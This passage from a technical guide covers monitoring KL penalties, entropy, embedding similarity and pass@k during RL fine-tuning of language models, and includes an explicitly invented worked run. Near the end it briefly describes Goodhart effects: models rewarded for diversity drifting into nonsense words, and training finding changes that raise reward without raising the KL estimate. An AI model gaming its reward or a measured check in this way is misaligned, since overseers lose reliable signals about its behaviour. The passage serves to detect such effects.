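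Trends on a fixed set of prompts are more informative than single values. Seven measures at 20 checkpoints give 140 comparisons, and about seven of these will cross a 5 per cent threshold by chance. *evalci* can correct for this. A simpler rule is to wait until the same change appears at two successive checkpoints, unless it is very large.

### What the signals mean together

The table compares each signal with its noise floor or the reference's value. Unless an entry says otherwise, token shift means the average difference between the full next-token distributions on the policy's own responses.

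| Likely diagnosis | KL estimate | Exact KL | Token shift | Reference log-probability | Entropy | Embedding similarity | Held-out score | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimator spike | k3 jumps, k1 barely moves | Steady | Steady | Steady | Steady | Steady | Steady at first | Find the token with the largest r; monitor with the exact KL; if k3 is in the loss, check the gradient |
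| True drift, harmful | Rises | Rises | Rises | Usually falls | Either way | Similarity to reference falls | Falls | Stop, return to the last good checkpoint, check the reward, then strengthen the penalty |
| Hidden narrowing | Low and steady | Low and steady | Small on own responses, large on stored ones | Rises | Falls | Policy's responses become more alike | Pass@1 holds or rises, pass@k falls | Read responses; check whether correct methods are disappearing; restore coverage |
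| Useful exploration | Rises | Rises | Often large at a few tokens | Falls | Steady or higher | Similarity to reference may fall; variety remains | Pass@1 and pass@k rise | Keep β as it is, or lower it, and keep checking |
| Sampling mismatch | Negative, or above zero before training | Disagrees with the estimate | Steady | Shifts without an update | Sampled and exact values differ | May shift if settings changed | Usually steady | Match temperature, top-p, engine and checkpoint, then rescore |
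| Over-tight penalty | Low | Low | Small | Near the reference's | Near the reference's | Near the noise floor | Levels off early | Rerun with a smaller β |
| Harmless rewording | High | High | Large | Falls | Either way | Near the noise floor | Steady | Check the answers; no correction needed |

Harmful drift and useful exploration can look the same in every column except the held-out score. Verma's rules stop a run, or return it to an earlier checkpoint, when a KL spike coincides with a falling held-out score. But his release rules also block a checkpoint whose improvement comes with a high KL, which, if applied strictly, would reject a policy that had found a correct but rare method. A high KL is a good reason to test whether the improvement holds on new problems before accepting or rejecting the checkpoint.

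He also treats low entropy alone as a warning, and stops a run only if the rewards within groups have become nearly identical and the held-out score has stopped improving too. Those conditions could miss a loss of diversity if the held-out score is pass@1. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes falling pass@k as a measurable result of lost diversity, so both pass@1 and pass@k belong in the log.

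### An invented run

The numbers in this example are invented. A policy trains on maths problems with a k3 penalty, and its responses stay at about 300 tokens. The checks use 200 fixed held-out problems with 16 responses to each.

| | Reference | Step 100 | Step 300 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged KL (k3), nats per token | 0 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| Exact KL(π‖π_ref), nats per token | 0 | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.022 |
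| Total variation on the policy's responses | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Reference log-probability, nats per token | −0.300 | −0.330 | −0.231 | −0.122 |
| Entropy, nats per token | 0.300 | 0.310 | 0.210 | 0.100 |
| Forward KL on stored responses, nats per response | 0 | 7 | 16 | 41 |
| Similarity among the policy's responses | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Similarity to the reference's responses | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
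| Pass@1 | 40% | 46% | 52% | 53% |
| Pass@16 | 78% | 79% | 74% | 62% |

At step 100 the policy looks healthy. Its text is slightly less likely under the reference model, its entropy is a little higher, and it solves more problems.

By step 300, the KL has barely changed since step 100 because two large changes nearly cancel. Entropy has fallen by 0.100 nats per token, and reference log-probability has risen by 0.099. The policy's responses have become more alike, and the forward KL on stored responses has more than doubled. Pass@1 is still rising, so the reward curve would also look good.

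Pass@16 isn't yet conclusive. The policy now fails 18 problems that it could solve at step 100 and solves eight that it couldn't, a net fall of five percentage points with a standard error of 2.5. At step 500 it fails 40 that it could solve at step 100 and solves six that it couldn't, a net fall of 17 points with a standard error of about 3. An engineer who waited for that clearer result would lose 200 steps.

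The pattern at step 300 matches hidden narrowing. The k3 estimate is somewhat low, but correcting it would add only 0.003 nats per token and wouldn't reveal the problem. A controller that kept the reverse KL at 0.02 would not have responded to it either. The next step is to read responses to the prompts whose similarity rose most and to rescore the stored responses that were correct. If these correct responses have also become much less likely, the policy is losing correct methods as well as mistakes. The engineer could then return to step 100 and add correct reference responses to the training groups, as *ARMOR* did, or penalise the forward KL on stored responses.

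### Which checks are independent

Agreement between two checks is weak evidence if the same fault could make both wrong. The table ranks the checks from most to least independent of the logged KL.

| Rank | Check | What it shares with the logged KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Held-out score from a program that knows the answers | The way the policy generates text |
| 2 | Embedding similarity | The way the policy generates text |
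| 3 | Forward KL on stored responses | Both models and the scoring code, but on different text |
| 4 | Exact KL on the policy's responses | Both models, the scoring code and the text |
| 5 | Reference log-probability and entropy from sampled tokens | All of these and the sampled tokens; together they make up k1 |
| 6 | Another of k1, k2 and k3 | The same value of r for every token |

Embedding similarity ranks below the held-out score because it adds the encoder's own errors and there is no correct answer to compare it with. The exact KL ranks fourth for independence, but it is the most direct test of whether the estimator is accurate. Scoring the responses with a separate program makes the exact KL more independent.

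Using a check as a reward, for example by rewarding the policy for varied embeddings, can make the check unreliable. Bajaj points to Goodhart's law, which states that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This happened when researchers rewarded the conversing models for diversity and the models drifted into nonsense words.

The KL estimate already has this weakness whenever it is used as a penalty, because training favours changes that raise the reward without raising the estimate. The policy that collapsed only in its final answers had changed in this way. A low KL reading is therefore weaker evidence when the KL is penalised than when the run only logs it.

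An engineer who uses a measure as a reward or penalty needs a separate check that isn't used in training. If the measure is embedding diversity, the engineer should check it with a different encoder and new prompts, and have a person read some of the responses. If the forward KL on stored responses becomes a penalty, the engineer should compute it on a second set of responses to different prompts as the check.

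Choosing the checkpoint that scores best on a measure also optimises for that measure, though mildly. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their measured scores have independent errors, the highest score will be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average. The chosen checkpoint's score should therefore come from prompts that weren't used to choose it.
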